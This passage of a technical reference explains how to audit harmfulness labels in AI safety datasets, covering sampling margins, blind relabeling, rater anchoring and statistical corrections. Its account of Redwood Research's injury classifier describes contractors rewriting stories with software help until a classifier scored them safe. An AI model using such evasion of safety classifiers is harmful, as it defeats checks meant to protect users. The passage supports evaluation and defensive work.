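| Plan | Labeled harmful | Labeled safe | Margin on error rate among harmful labels (10%) | Margin on miss rate (12.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | about 60 | about 2,440 | ±7.5 points | ±7.6 points |
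| 20% harmful, 80% safe | 500 | 2,000 | ±2.3 points | ±8.4 points |
| Equal split | 1,250 | 1,250 | ±1.2 points | ±10.6 points |

The plain sample gives the most precise estimate of the miss rate of the three, because it contains the most safe labels. The 20:80 split makes that estimate slightly less precise, but it cuts the margin of error on harmful labels by more than two-thirds. Webber found that this split gave close to the narrowest possible interval for recall across a range of searches. An equal split is a poor choice for an auditor who mainly worries about missed harms.

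Small samples can also bias the estimated miss rate. In one of Webber's examples, a search had found 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so the true miss rate was 75%. When he worked out every possible result of sampling 100 documents the search had returned and 100 it hadn't, the estimates averaged 69%. Some samples contained no missed documents, which gave an estimated miss rate of 0%.

The normal approximation is also unreliable for miss rates. In an official evaluation of legal search tools, it gave one team an upper limit of 107% for recall, even though the team had missed documents known to be relevant. Webber recommends a simulation instead. For each stratum, a computer draws thousands of plausible totals of harmful items, given what the auditors found in the sample. It then computes a miss rate from each pair of totals, sorts the results, and cuts off the lowest and highest 2.5%. For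 the invented dataset, this gives an interval of roughly 5% to 22%.

### How many items to read

Auditors can turn the margin formula around to find the sample size for a margin m:

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96/m)²

The following figures are for 95% confidence and a dataset much larger than the sample. The table leaves out margins of error as large as the rate itself, because the true rate could then be zero.

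| Expected error rate | Margin of ±0.5 points | Margin of ±1 point | Margin of ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,522 | – | – |
| 2% | 3,012 | 753 | – |
| 5% | 7,300 | 1,825 | 457 |
| 10% | 13,830 | 3,458 | 865 |
| 20% | 24,587 | 6,147 | 1,537 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. To choose a sample size, the auditors also have to guess the error rate before they measure it. Guessing high is safer, because below 50% a higher rate needs a larger sample for the same margin.

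When an error is rare, the estimate of its rate needs a smaller margin to be worth reporting. To measure the 0.31% error rate among safe labels to within 0.1 points, the auditors would have to read about 11,800 responses, or 10,500 after the finite population correction. The exact interval would extend slightly more than 0.1 points above the estimate. If the auditors only need to decide whether to accept a batch, they can often stop much sooner.

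### What published datasets report

Few dataset creators publish an error rate, and fewer still show how precise it is. In Klie and colleagues' survey, 298 of the 591 papers described datasets that people had written or labeled, and only 18% of those reported an error rate. The average reported rate was 8.27% and the median was 6.00%.

These figures don't show how many labels are wrong in a typical dataset, because they come only from creators who checked and published the result. They also cover tasks far beyond safety. Klie and colleagues suspect that their survey makes quality management look better than it generally is, because it drew on leading conferences and a volunteer-run list that favors popular datasets.

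Klie and colleagues recorded 80 error rates, 64 of which came from a subset of the data. The median sample had 200 items, but a few large samples raised the mean to about 1,306. None of the papers gave a statistical reason for the sample size, and most used a round number, such as 100 or 200, or a percentage of the dataset. When Klie and colleagues computed exact 95% confidence intervals for the reported rates, almost all were very wide. For example, the median error rate of 6% in a sample of 200 items would have an interval of about 3% to 10%.

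They recommend reading at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, and publishing an interval with the error rate. At an error rate of 5%, a sample of 500 gives a margin of about 2 percentage points. That sample is too small for measuring rare missed harms, though. In the invented dataset, a sample of 500 items labeled safe would contain one or two missed harms on average, and about a fifth of such samples would contain none.

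Later surveys mostly count quality checks of any kind, so they don't update the 18% figure, but they suggest that reporting is still inconsistent. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) found that about half of the 69 hate-speech datasets it examined had no clearly reported quality assurance. Only ten had outside experts check a subset of the labels. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that 23% of 39 papers introducing multiple-choice tests reported no quality control.

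*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) found that quality-assurance reporting rose at several conferences between 2022 and 2024. The largest of these surveys, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labeling and evaluation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved over the period, but more slowly after 2022. Papers gave the number of items for 86% of tasks, but for only 19% did they report whether the annotators had received training.

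A larger sample can't fix a problem with the reference labels. The team that built TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organizations, checked 300 items and estimated an error rate of 6.7%. Other researchers later rechecked the whole dataset and put the rate at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues cite this as a reason to inspect larger samples, but sample size can't explain the gap. The exact 95% confidence interval for 20 errors in 300 items is about 4% to 10%, and a random sample of 300 from a dataset with a 23.9% error rate would contain about 72 errors. If the original sample was random, the two teams must have judged the labels differently.

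The RVL-CDIP audit shows a smaller gap of the same kind. An earlier audit by the same research group had sampled 1,000 training documents from each of the 16 categories and found an error rate of 8.1%. The full review found 8.97% on the same part of the data, a difference of about twice the sampling margin of 0.4 points. Larson and Leach suggest that reviewers who read a whole category see more of its borderline cases, and that some errors become visible only across many documents. For instance, press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation", which the reviewers noticed only after reading many of both.

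## Relabeling blind with independent raters

People who have seen an item's existing label tend to agree with it, so an audit that shows them the label can underestimate the error rate. Auditors therefore use blind relabeling, in which someone labels each randomly sampled item again without seeing its first label or knowing why it is in the audit.

### The procedure

The auditors first remove the label, the labeler's name, any classifier score and the source from each item. They remove the source because a rater who knows that a response came from a deliberate attack on the chatbot will expect it to be harmful. They also shuffle the items, because listing all the harmful responses first would reveal the labels.

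If the audit includes items already suspected of being mislabeled, the auditors mix them with ordinary ones. Raters who receive only suspect items soon learn to expect harmful responses and may start flagging harmless ones. The auditors keep a private record of which items came from the random sample, because counting the suspect items would inflate the estimated error rate.

The mix also affects how much harm raters miss. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target. They missed 7% of targets when the target appeared half the time, 16% when it appeared a tenth of the time, and 30% when it appeared 1% of the time. If the same holds for reading text, raters will catch more of the harm in a batch with many harmful responses than in a random sample. That helps the audit,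 but a miss rate measured on such a batch will understate how often raters miss harm when they rarely see it.

People other than the original labelers do the relabeling, since someone who misread the policy the first time will probably misread it again. If two new raters label each item, they work separately and don't discuss it. When the labels differ, a more trusted judge decides, ideally without knowing which label came first.

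### Why auditors shouldn't just check the existing labels

In verification, the auditor sees the existing label and confirms or corrects it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that seeing a label can change the verdict a great deal. This is a drawback of verification, which looks efficient because most labels are right. In the paper's main experiment, online workers tagged 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines, with five workers per quote. Some workers saw only the quote, while others also saw tags that GPT-4 had suggested, which they were free to ignore.

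A majority of the workers chose 40% of GPT-4's tags when they saw no suggestions and 81–87% when they did, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. All five workers chose 8% of the tags without suggestions and 38% when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance. High agreement among people who have all seen the same label is therefore poor evidence that the label is right.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues found that its average F1 was 0.47 when scored against the unaided workers and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions. The workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster, although they spent some of their time on an extra question about the suggestions. They failed simple tests of understanding about as often as the unaided workers, so these tests would not have revealed the problem.

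These tags were subjective, and several could fit the same quote. The effect was much smaller among trained mammogram readers. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) studied 1.1 million women whose scans two readers had examined in turn. At some English screening centres, the second reader could see whether the first wanted to recall the woman for more tests, while at others the software hid this decision.

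When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if they could see the first reader's decision and 69.8% of the time if they couldn't. Across all screenings, the second reader disagreed with 33.0% of visible recalls and 38.6% of hidden ones. Only disagreements automatically went to arbitration, so a second reader who went along with a mistaken recall could remove the chance to correct it.

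Second readers recalled 2.3% of the women the first reader had cleared, whether or not they could see that decision. That is mildly reassuring for an auditor looking for missed harms, who mostly reads items labeled safe. However, Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which screening caught 83% of cancers with blind second reading and 76% without it, though blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. The English comparison is also observational. First readers recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader was blind, even though first readers had no earlier decision to see at any centre, so the centres probably differed in other ways.

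Psychologists call this pull toward a first answer anchoring. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) reviews earlier research which found that expertise reduces anchoring but does not remove it. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), a model's suggestions biased expert annotators toward its labels, and in one of two subject areas the bias lasted after the suggestions stopped. An auditor who has spent a week verifying labels may therefore be a poor choice for blind relabeling the week after.

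*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) provides some evidence on the other side. Students corrected so many of the suggested labels that the researchers thought the students were less prone to accept a model's errors.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) proposes that people make fewer corrections when a correction takes more effort, and that the first few labels they see affect how much they trust the rest. Both effects would be a problem in a typical audit. Confirming a label often takes one click, while overturning it requires a written reason. In the invented dataset, only one label in 185 is wrong, so the first few labels a verifier sees would probably all be correct.

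None of these studies measured how much seeing the existing label influences raters who judge harmfulness. In the tasks they did cover, the effect ranged from about 5 percentage points to more than 40, so an auditor who has shown raters the label can't confidently correct for it afterward. Hiding the label is much easier. If raters have to see it, auditors can at least require as much work to confirm the label as to reject it.

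### What disagreement reveals

Suppose two raters label the same items blind. Each misses a share b of the truly harmful items and wrongly flags a share a of the safe ones, and their errors are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake on an item makes the other's no more likely. They disagree about a harmful item when exactly one of them misses it. The chance that the first misses it and the second catches it is b(1 − b), and the reverse is equally likely. The same reasoning applies to safe items, so with prevalence π the expected disagreement rate is

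D = 2πb(1 − b) + 2(1 − π)a(1 − a)

Suppose a second team relabels the whole invented dataset and is exactly as accurate as the first, with b = 12.2%, a = 0.25% and π = 2.46%. The formula gives a disagreement rate of 0.53% + 0.48% = 1.01%. The teams would disagree on about 1,006 responses, of which 527 are harmful and 479 safe.

The original labels contain only 540 errors. An auditor who counted every disagreement as an original error would report a rate almost twice the true one, because the second team's mistakes also cause disagreements. A perfect adjudicator would correct this overcount and find 503 of the 540 errors. The remaining 37 or so are errors that both teams made, almost all of them missed harms.

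A disagreement rate on its own can't reveal how much harm the raters miss, because one equation can't determine both a and b. All the pairs of raters below would disagree on about 1,006 responses:

| Miss rate (b) | False-alarm rate (a) | Disagreements on harmful responses | Disagreements on safe responses | Harmful responses both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.52% | 0 | 1,006 | 0 |
| 12.2% | 0.25% | 527 | 479 | 37 |
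| 20% | 0.11% | 787 | 219 | 98 |
| 28.6% | 0% | 1,006 | 0 | 202 |

Disagreement can even be low because raters miss most of the harmful items. The term b(1 − b) is largest when raters miss half of them and shrinks as they miss more, so two raters who each miss 90% of harmful items disagree about them as often as two who each miss 10%.

Adjudication supplies some of the missing information, because it shows which disagreements were about harmful items. Call their number H, and let C be the number of harmful items that both raters caught. Among T harmful items, the expected values are C = T(1 − b)² and H = 2Tb(1 − b), while the number that both miss is M = Tb². It follows that H² = 4CM, or

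M = H²/(4C)

For the invented dataset, this gives the correct answer, 527²/(4 × 1,897), or about 37. Ecologists use the same logic to estimate, after two rounds of trapping, how many animals they never caught. The formula is valid only if the raters' errors are independent.

### The Redwood injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran one of the more ambitious double-labeling efforts for a project that Ziegler and colleagues described in 2022. The researchers wanted to train a classifier that would almost never miss a specific kind of bad output, and they chose injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which the classifier had to reject if it introduced a new injury. Surge AI, which supplied some of the labelers, described the goal as an extremely low rate of missed violence ("think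 99.999% reliability").

Redwood's staff chose the correct answers for the ten-item entry test and later audited some of the contractors' labels. They also hid each excerpt's source, so labelers could not tell an ordinary story from one written to fool the classifier.

The researchers put less effort into labeling the training data than the test data, collecting only one label for 89% of the training excerpts. When labels for the rest conflicted, they used a staff member's label if there was one, and otherwise the most common label. They broke ties in favor of the more injurious label. Breaking ties this way suited a classifier meant to be cautious, but it would bias an audit, because it counts doubtful cases as harmful without anyone looking at them again.

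For the main test set, two people labeled each of 100,033 excerpts, and a more trusted auditor gave a third label on the 391 excerpts (0.391%) where they disagreed. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler said that labeling a fresh set of filtered outputs for each of the four classifiers would have taken four times as many labels, so the team reused one labeled set and adjusted the results statistically.

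The researchers also tested the classifiers on adversarial excerpts. Contractors took an excerpt that contained an injury and rewrote it, with software suggesting word changes, until a classifier scored it as safe. They were supposed to keep the injury. In one rewrite from an earlier round, two characters practice with swords, and one glares at his trouser leg as the cloth darkens from inside. The researchers considered this vague but injurious, since the dark patch is presumably blood.

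Labelers disagreed at least 26 times as often about the adversarial excerpts as about the ordinary ones, but the exact rate is unclear. Ziegler and colleagues report 351 disagreements, or 10.2%, which implies about 3,440 adversarial excerpts. The paper gives no count near that, and 351 would be 22% of the 1,584 excerpts in the published adversarial test set. The percentage may cover rewrites that the researchers left out of the final set, or one of the figures may be wrong.

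Some of these disagreements were probably cases with no clear answer rather than mistakes. Because of a miscommunication with the labeling vendor, labelers had no "Unsure" option for the test set, and many borderline adversarial excerpts ended up labeled injurious. When labelers did have that option, for similar rewrites collected for training, they marked 30% of them "Unsure" at first and 20% by the end.

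The low disagreement on the main test set shows that most ordinary excerpts were easy to label, but not that the labels were accurate enough to measure a classifier this good. Each of the four classifiers had two or three recorded misses, but these involved only four distinct excerpts, and the researchers thought only one of those was clearly an injury.

In the AXRP interview, Ziegler blamed the definition of injury, which he said was too broad. The team had told labelers to count ambiguous cases as injuries. This made sense for training, but it meant the test measured how well the classifiers handled borderline examples. He wished they had used a narrow definition of catastrophe for testing and a broader one for training.

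### How many injuries both labelers could have missed

Doubtful injury labels can make a classifier look worse than it is, while injuries that both labelers missed can make it look better. The following estimate of the number of missed injuries is this reference's own, not Redwood's.

Suppose that all 391 disagreements concerned real injuries, that the auditor settled every one correctly, and that the two labelers made independent errors at the same rate. Of the 2,447 excerpts labeled injurious, both labelers would then have caught 2,447 − 391 = 2,056. The formula gives

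M = 391²/(4 × 2,056) = 18.6

So both labelers would have missed about 19 more injuries. Each would have missed 8.7% of injuries, so one labeler alone would have missed about 214. On these assumptions, the second label and the auditor removed more than 90% of those errors.

If all the disagreements concerned harmless excerpts instead, neither labeler would appear to have missed an injury, and the estimate would be about zero. If half concerned injuries, it would be about four. The estimate would also be lower if one labeler had missed more injuries than the other. Nineteen is therefore the highest estimate consistent with these disagreements if errors are independent.

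The 19 unrecorded injuries are a tiny share of the 100,033 excerpts, but they could greatly raise a miss rate based on only two or three recorded misses. If a classifier with two recorded misses also let through all 19, its miss rate would be 21 of 2,466, or 0.85%, instead of 0.08%. It would probably catch some of them, especially those the labelers missed through inattention. The classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts, so even if the unrecorded injuries looked harmless, a classifier would probably reject about five of them and let 14 through, which would still make its miss rate eight times the recorded one.

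Checking a few thousand more labels would not settle the matter. If 19 of the 97,586 excerpts labeled safe are missed injuries, an auditor would find one in about every 5,100. A random sample of 1,000 would have only an 18% chance of containing any.

### Why raters make the same mistakes

The estimate of 19 is too low if the labelers tended to miss the same injuries. Raters who never see each other's labels can still make the same mistakes because they read the same items under the same instructions.

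Hard items are enough to cause this. Suppose two raters, like the one in the earlier gold-item example, each miss 1% of blatant harm and half of the subtle 20%. In the invented dataset, they would both miss about 123 harmful responses, nearly all of them subtle. They would disagree on 285 and both catch 2,052, so the formula would estimate that they both missed only 10. This estimate is too low by a factor of 12, even though the raters don't influence each other, because the formula treats every harmful response as equally easy to miss.

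Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, offer a way to measure the problem. They showed people the same displays twice and compared the share of targets missed both times, P₁₂, with the shares missed the first time, P₁, and the second time, P₂. If the errors are random, P₁₂ should equal P₁ × P₂. If people always miss the same targets, it should equal the smaller of P₁ and P₂. For results in between, they estimate the share of targets, d, that people miss every time:

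d = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂)/(1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂)

The same calculation works for two raters. In the example with subtle harm, each rater misses 10.8% of harmful responses and both miss 5.0%, so d is 4.6%. Under the model, the remaining misses are random slips, which occur at a rate of 6.5%. An auditor who estimated the miss rate from the adjudicated disagreements would also get 6.5%, because items that everyone misses never cause a disagreement.

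In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people searched for a letter T among letter Ls on a plain background, and their errors were almost entirely random. This shows that shared misses are not inevitable, but the task was very clear, and each person's second attempt was compared only with their own first. Harmful text is often less clear, as in the example of the sword fight with the darkening trouser leg.

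Shared guidelines can produce errors that relabeling will not expose. If the guidelines lead raters to treat any response with a safety warning as safe, they will all mark dangerous instructions as safe when they end with a warning. Shared training can have the same effect. Redwood's labelers worked from one definition of injury, and an entry test of ten excerpts could cover only a few of the ways a story can imply an injury. If the labelers all overlooked the same 5% of injuries for such a reason, the test set would contain about 130 missed injuries in addition to the 19, and the number of disagreements would still be 391.

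If people become less watchful when they seldom see harm, this will happen to both raters when each reads thousands of safe responses.

Auditors can measure how often two raters miss the same items by having both label gold items known to be harmful. Suppose each rater misses 20 of 200 such items. The two raters should have about two misses in common if their errors are independent, and as many as 20 if they make the same mistakes. This test works only if the gold items include subtle cases. Statistical models that infer the correct labels from many raters' labels usually assume independent errors too, so auditors still need the test when they add more raters with the same training.

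Auditors can also choose raters who are likely to make different mistakes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which pairs of readers missed fewer targets than single readers. It also describes research in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type than when one person looked for every type. In a safety audit, one rater could look for dangerous technical advice while another looked for encouragement of self-harm. Each would then be looking for harms that the other might overlook as outside their task. The formula for M no longer applies to such a pair, since their miss rates differ from one kind of harm to the next, but together they may miss fewer harms.

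## Correcting for the auditors' own mistakes

Auditors' mistakes bias the estimated error rate, and reading more items doesn't remove the bias. If auditors know how often they make each kind of mistake, for example from gold items, they can correct the bias. Without any trusted verdicts, they can still estimate their accuracy, but only by assuming that their mistakes are independent.

### Which way the bias runs

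An auditor's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful items that the auditor marks harmful, or 1 minus the miss rate. Specificity is the share of truly safe items that the auditor marks safe, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate.

Suppose auditors with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% reread 500 of the responses labeled harmful in the invented dataset. Of these, 450 are truly harmful and 50 are safe. The auditors correctly mark 49 of the 50 safe responses as safe, but they also mark 45 of the 450 harmful ones as safe. They count 94 wrong labels instead of 50 and report an error rate of 18.8% instead of 10%.

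If π is the share of items that are truly harmful and q is the share that the auditors mark harmful, the bias is

q − π = (1 − specificity)(1 − π) − (1 − sensitivity)π

For these auditors, the bias is positive when less than a sixth of the items are harmful and negative when more are. They will find too much harm among the responses labeled safe and too little among those labeled harmful, and both mistakes make the labels look worse than they are. When most labels are correct, auditors have far more chances to overturn a correct label than to overlook a wrong one. An audit can still make the labels look better than they are if the auditors rarely mistake safe responses for harmful ones and tend to miss the same harm as the labelers.

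### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and worked out how to adjust it. In an audit, the items marked harmful are the harmful ones that the auditors caught plus the safe ones that they wrongly flagged:

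q = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (q + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The auditors in the example marked 406 of 500 responses harmful, so q is 0.812. The formula gives (0.812 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.90. So 90% of the responses are harmful and 10% of the labels are wrong, which is correct. The formula fails only when its denominator is zero, which means the auditors are as likely to flag a safe response as a harmful one and their verdicts carry no information.

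The correction requires knowing the auditors' accuracy on the items they audit, which may differ from their accuracy on gold items. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, suggest that a lack of suitable accuracy data may be the largest barrier to using the method. Suppose, for example, that the labelers and auditors all perform like the rater in the earlier gold-item example, who misses mainly subtle harm. On gold items with the same mix, the auditors' sensitivity would be 89%. But most of the harm that the labelers missed is subtle, and the auditors would catch only 54% of it. Even with perfect specificity, a correction based on the 89% figure would recover only about 60% of the missed harms. It is safer to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each stratum, using expert-checked items from that stratum.

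### When the corrected rate is negative

Suppose the auditors reread 2,000 responses labeled safe and flag 15 of them, or 0.75%. On gold items, their sensitivity was 90% and their specificity 99%. The corrected rate is

(0.0075 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = −0.28%

A dataset cannot contain a negative number of missed harms. The estimate is negative because the auditors flagged fewer responses than their false-alarm rate predicts. With a specificity of 99%, they would be expected to flag about 20 responses even if none were harmful. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the estimator often gives negative results.

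A negative corrected rate can arise by chance. It can also arise because the assumed accuracy is wrong for these items, which is likely if the auditors chose safe gold items that look alarming. Their specificity on ordinary responses might then be 99.5% instead of 99%, and the same 15 flags would give a corrected rate of +0.28%, close to the true 0.31%. A negative rate is therefore a reason to recheck the gold items. Auditors can report zero as their best estimate, but they still need to report how high the true rate could be.

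### Adding the uncertainty in the auditors' accuracy

Auditors know their sensitivity and specificity only from a limited number of gold items, and this makes the corrected rate less certain. With n audited items, m harmful gold items and r safe ones, Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance is

Var(π) = [q(1 − q)/n + π² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m + (1 − π)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/r]/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

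The first term in the brackets comes from the audit sample, and the other two come from the gold items. The denominator magnifies all three when the auditors are inaccurate.

In the example of 500 responses labeled harmful, suppose the auditors measured their accuracy on 200 harmful and 200 safe gold items. The table gives the margin of error at 95% confidence, without the finite population correction:

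| What the auditors know | Margin on the 10% error rate |
|---|---|
| Their verdicts are always correct | ±2.6 points |
| They make mistakes, at rates they know exactly | ±3.9 points |
| They make mistakes, at rates estimated from 400 gold items | ±5.8 points |

If the auditors read all 2,400 responses labeled harmful but used no additional gold items, the margin of error would still be over 4 percentage points. If the audit with the negative estimate used 200 harmful gold items and 1,000 safe ones, its interval would run from −1.1% to 0.5%, so the dataset could contain between 0 and about 520 missed harms.

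A corrected estimate can be very imprecise when the accuracy data come from few people, as a medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. An earlier validation study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Correcting for both lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which the validation study had measured on only 32 people.

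Rogan and Gladen's interval relies on the same normal approximation as the 1.96 rule. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the interval is known to perform poorly for this reason. But the exact alternatives the paper examines, including Clopper and Pearson's, treat sensitivity and specificity as known.

Edwards and colleagues suggest the bootstrap as another option. It works much like Webber's simulation for miss rates, except that the computer draws new samples, with repeats allowed, from the audit results and the gold results themselves. But the bootstrap fails if the auditors made no mistakes on the gold items, because every new sample of those items would also contain no mistakes.

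### Estimating accuracy without trusted labels

If several raters have labeled the same items, auditors can estimate each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They designed it for patient records, where the true answer was often unavailable.

Suppose three raters blindly relabel 1,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful, though nobody knows this. Rater A has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, while B and C each have 60% and 90%. The method works as follows:

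1. **Take majority votes.** At least two raters mark 169 of the responses harmful, so the first estimate of the prevalence is 16.9%.
2. **Estimate each rater's confusion table**, which records how often the rater marks harmful and safe items each way. Judged against the majority votes, A has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95%, and B and C have 74% and 91%.
3. **Reweight the votes.** For each response, multiply the prevalence by the probability that each rater would vote as they did if the response were harmful. Do the same on the assumption that it is safe. If only A voted harmful, the results are 0.169 × 0.911 × 0.264 × 0.264 = 0.011 and 0.831 × 0.050 × 0.909 × 0.909 = 0.034. The probability that the response is harmful is the first result divided by the sum of the two, or 24%.
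4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3** until the numbers stop changing. The confusion tables now use the probabilities in place of the majority votes, so a response with a 24% probability counts as 0.24 of a harmful response and 0.76 of a safe one.

The table shows the results when each pattern of votes occurs as often as expected:

| Who voted "harmful" | Responses | Majority verdict | Probability of harm, first pass | Probability of harm, final |
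|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 65 | Harmful | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| A and one other | 89 | Harmful | 90% | 97% |
| A only | 42 | Safe | 24% | 69% |
| B and C only | 15 | Harmful | 56% | 48% |
| B only or C only | 151 | Safe | 4% | 6% |
| Nobody | 638 | Safe | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The method gives A more weight than B and C combined. The estimated prevalence rises from 16.9% to the correct 20%, and the number of wrong verdicts falls from about 52 to 36.

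The gains on real data vary. In *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) compare methods on three public datasets labeled by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Compared with majority voting, the Dawid-Skene method cut the share of wrong labels from 21.3% to 12.0% on one dataset, from 10.3% to 7.3% on another, and from 34.9% to 30.0% on the third. They warn that the method can settle on a local optimum instead of the best solution, so a good starting point matters. A few trusted labels can also reduce its errors.

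### Why three independent raters matter

Two raters can produce four patterns of votes. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, so only three are independent. But the model has five unknowns, the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity, so many different sets of values would fit equally well. Adding a third rater raises the number of unknowns to seven, but it also raises the number of patterns to eight, which gives seven independent shares to match.

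Ibrahim and colleagues give the conditions for the model to be identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine a single answer. At least three raters must label many of the same items, and each rater's votes must carry some information about the truth. The raters' errors must also be conditionally independent, meaning independent among truly harmful items and, separately, among safe ones.

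Even then, the data fit equally well if "harmful" and "safe" are swapped and every good rater is treated as a terrible one. Auditors rule this out by assuming that raters do better than chance. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) develops a method that needs only pairs of raters to label the same items. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that it works if, for each label, the pool includes experts who recognize it almost perfectly. This is a strong assumption when the raters' accuracy is unknown.

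Independence is the weakest of these assumptions, since raters with the same training tend to miss the same harms. If all three miss the harm in a response, their agreement counts in the model as strong evidence that the response is safe. Auditors may not be able to detect this problem from the data, because a model with seven unknowns can usually fit seven numbers perfectly even when its assumptions are false. With a fourth rater there are 15 numbers and nine unknowns, so auditors can at least check whether the model fits.

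Ibrahim and colleagues also describe methods that group raters with similar errors before combining their votes. These methods outperformed the ordinary model in simulations with correlated raters, but they can't detect errors that every group shares.

### Panels of language models

Language models can relabel a whole dataset cheaply, but the Dawid-Skene model requires independent raters, and a panel of models may not meet that requirement even if they come from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the reference was the majority vote of 100 people.

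All nine models gave the wrong answer on 51 pairs (5.1%), although independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. To summarize the overlap, Kohli computes an effective number of votes:

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth less than 2.6.

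The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if the errors had been independent. Across this and three other datasets, neither the Dawid-Skene method nor weighting the votes by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs that divided the human annotators. The tests didn't cover harmfulness, but they suggest that agreement among models is no better proof than agreement among people.

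### Calibrating a model judge with human labels

Auditors can measure a judge model's mistakes on a small set of human labels instead of trusting its outputs. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to certify that a language model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, α. The same test can certify that a dataset's label error rate is below α if each wrong label counts as a failure.

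Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 15% of the 2,400 harmful labels in the invented dataset are wrong. People check a random 400 and find 40 wrong. A model judge reviews the same 400, catches 36 of the 40 errors and wrongly flags 18 of the 360 correct labels. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is therefore 90% and its false-positive rate (FPR) is 5%. The developer then works out how many labels this judge would flag if exactly 15% were wrong:

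α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)α = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 17.75%

This is the Rogan-Gladen equation again, applied to the limit instead of the result. The judge now reviews the other 2,000 labels. To allow for chance, the developer certifies the dataset only if the judge flags fewer than

α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]

where n is 2,000 and the human-checked set contains n₁ wrong labels and n₀ correct ones. The cutoff here is 15.3%. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the judge should flag about 13.5%, so the dataset would pass.

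Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of certifying something that should fail is at most 5%, plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. They call this finite-sample control, but because of the extra terms, the true risk can exceed 5% when the human-checked set is small. They acknowledge that their approximations may be less accurate for very small sets and rare failures. The guarantee also assumes that the human labels are correct and that the developer didn't use the same labels to choose the judge.

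They tested the method on two datasets of toxic and hateful comments, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, where small language models classified the comments and Llama or other models judged the classifications. They also tested it on SafeRLHF, which contains safety labels for responses from the chatbot Alpaca-7B. Across 1,000 repetitions of each test, the rate of false certifications stayed near the 5% target. With a reliable judge, the method was much more likely to certify models that should pass than a test using only the human labels. With a poor judge, it could do worse than that test.

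In the comment tests, the judge saw the classifier's verdict before giving its own. This is less of a problem here than for uncalibrated auditors, because the human-checked set measures the judge's accuracy under the same conditions.

A rival method, prediction-powered inference, often did better. It adjusts the failure rate found in the human-checked set by a weighted difference between the failure rates the judge reports on the large set and on the human-checked set. It doesn't require separate estimates of the judge's TPR and FPR. Neither method did as well as a hypothetical test that used the judge's exact TPR and FPR, a shortfall that Feng and colleagues call the "oracle gap".

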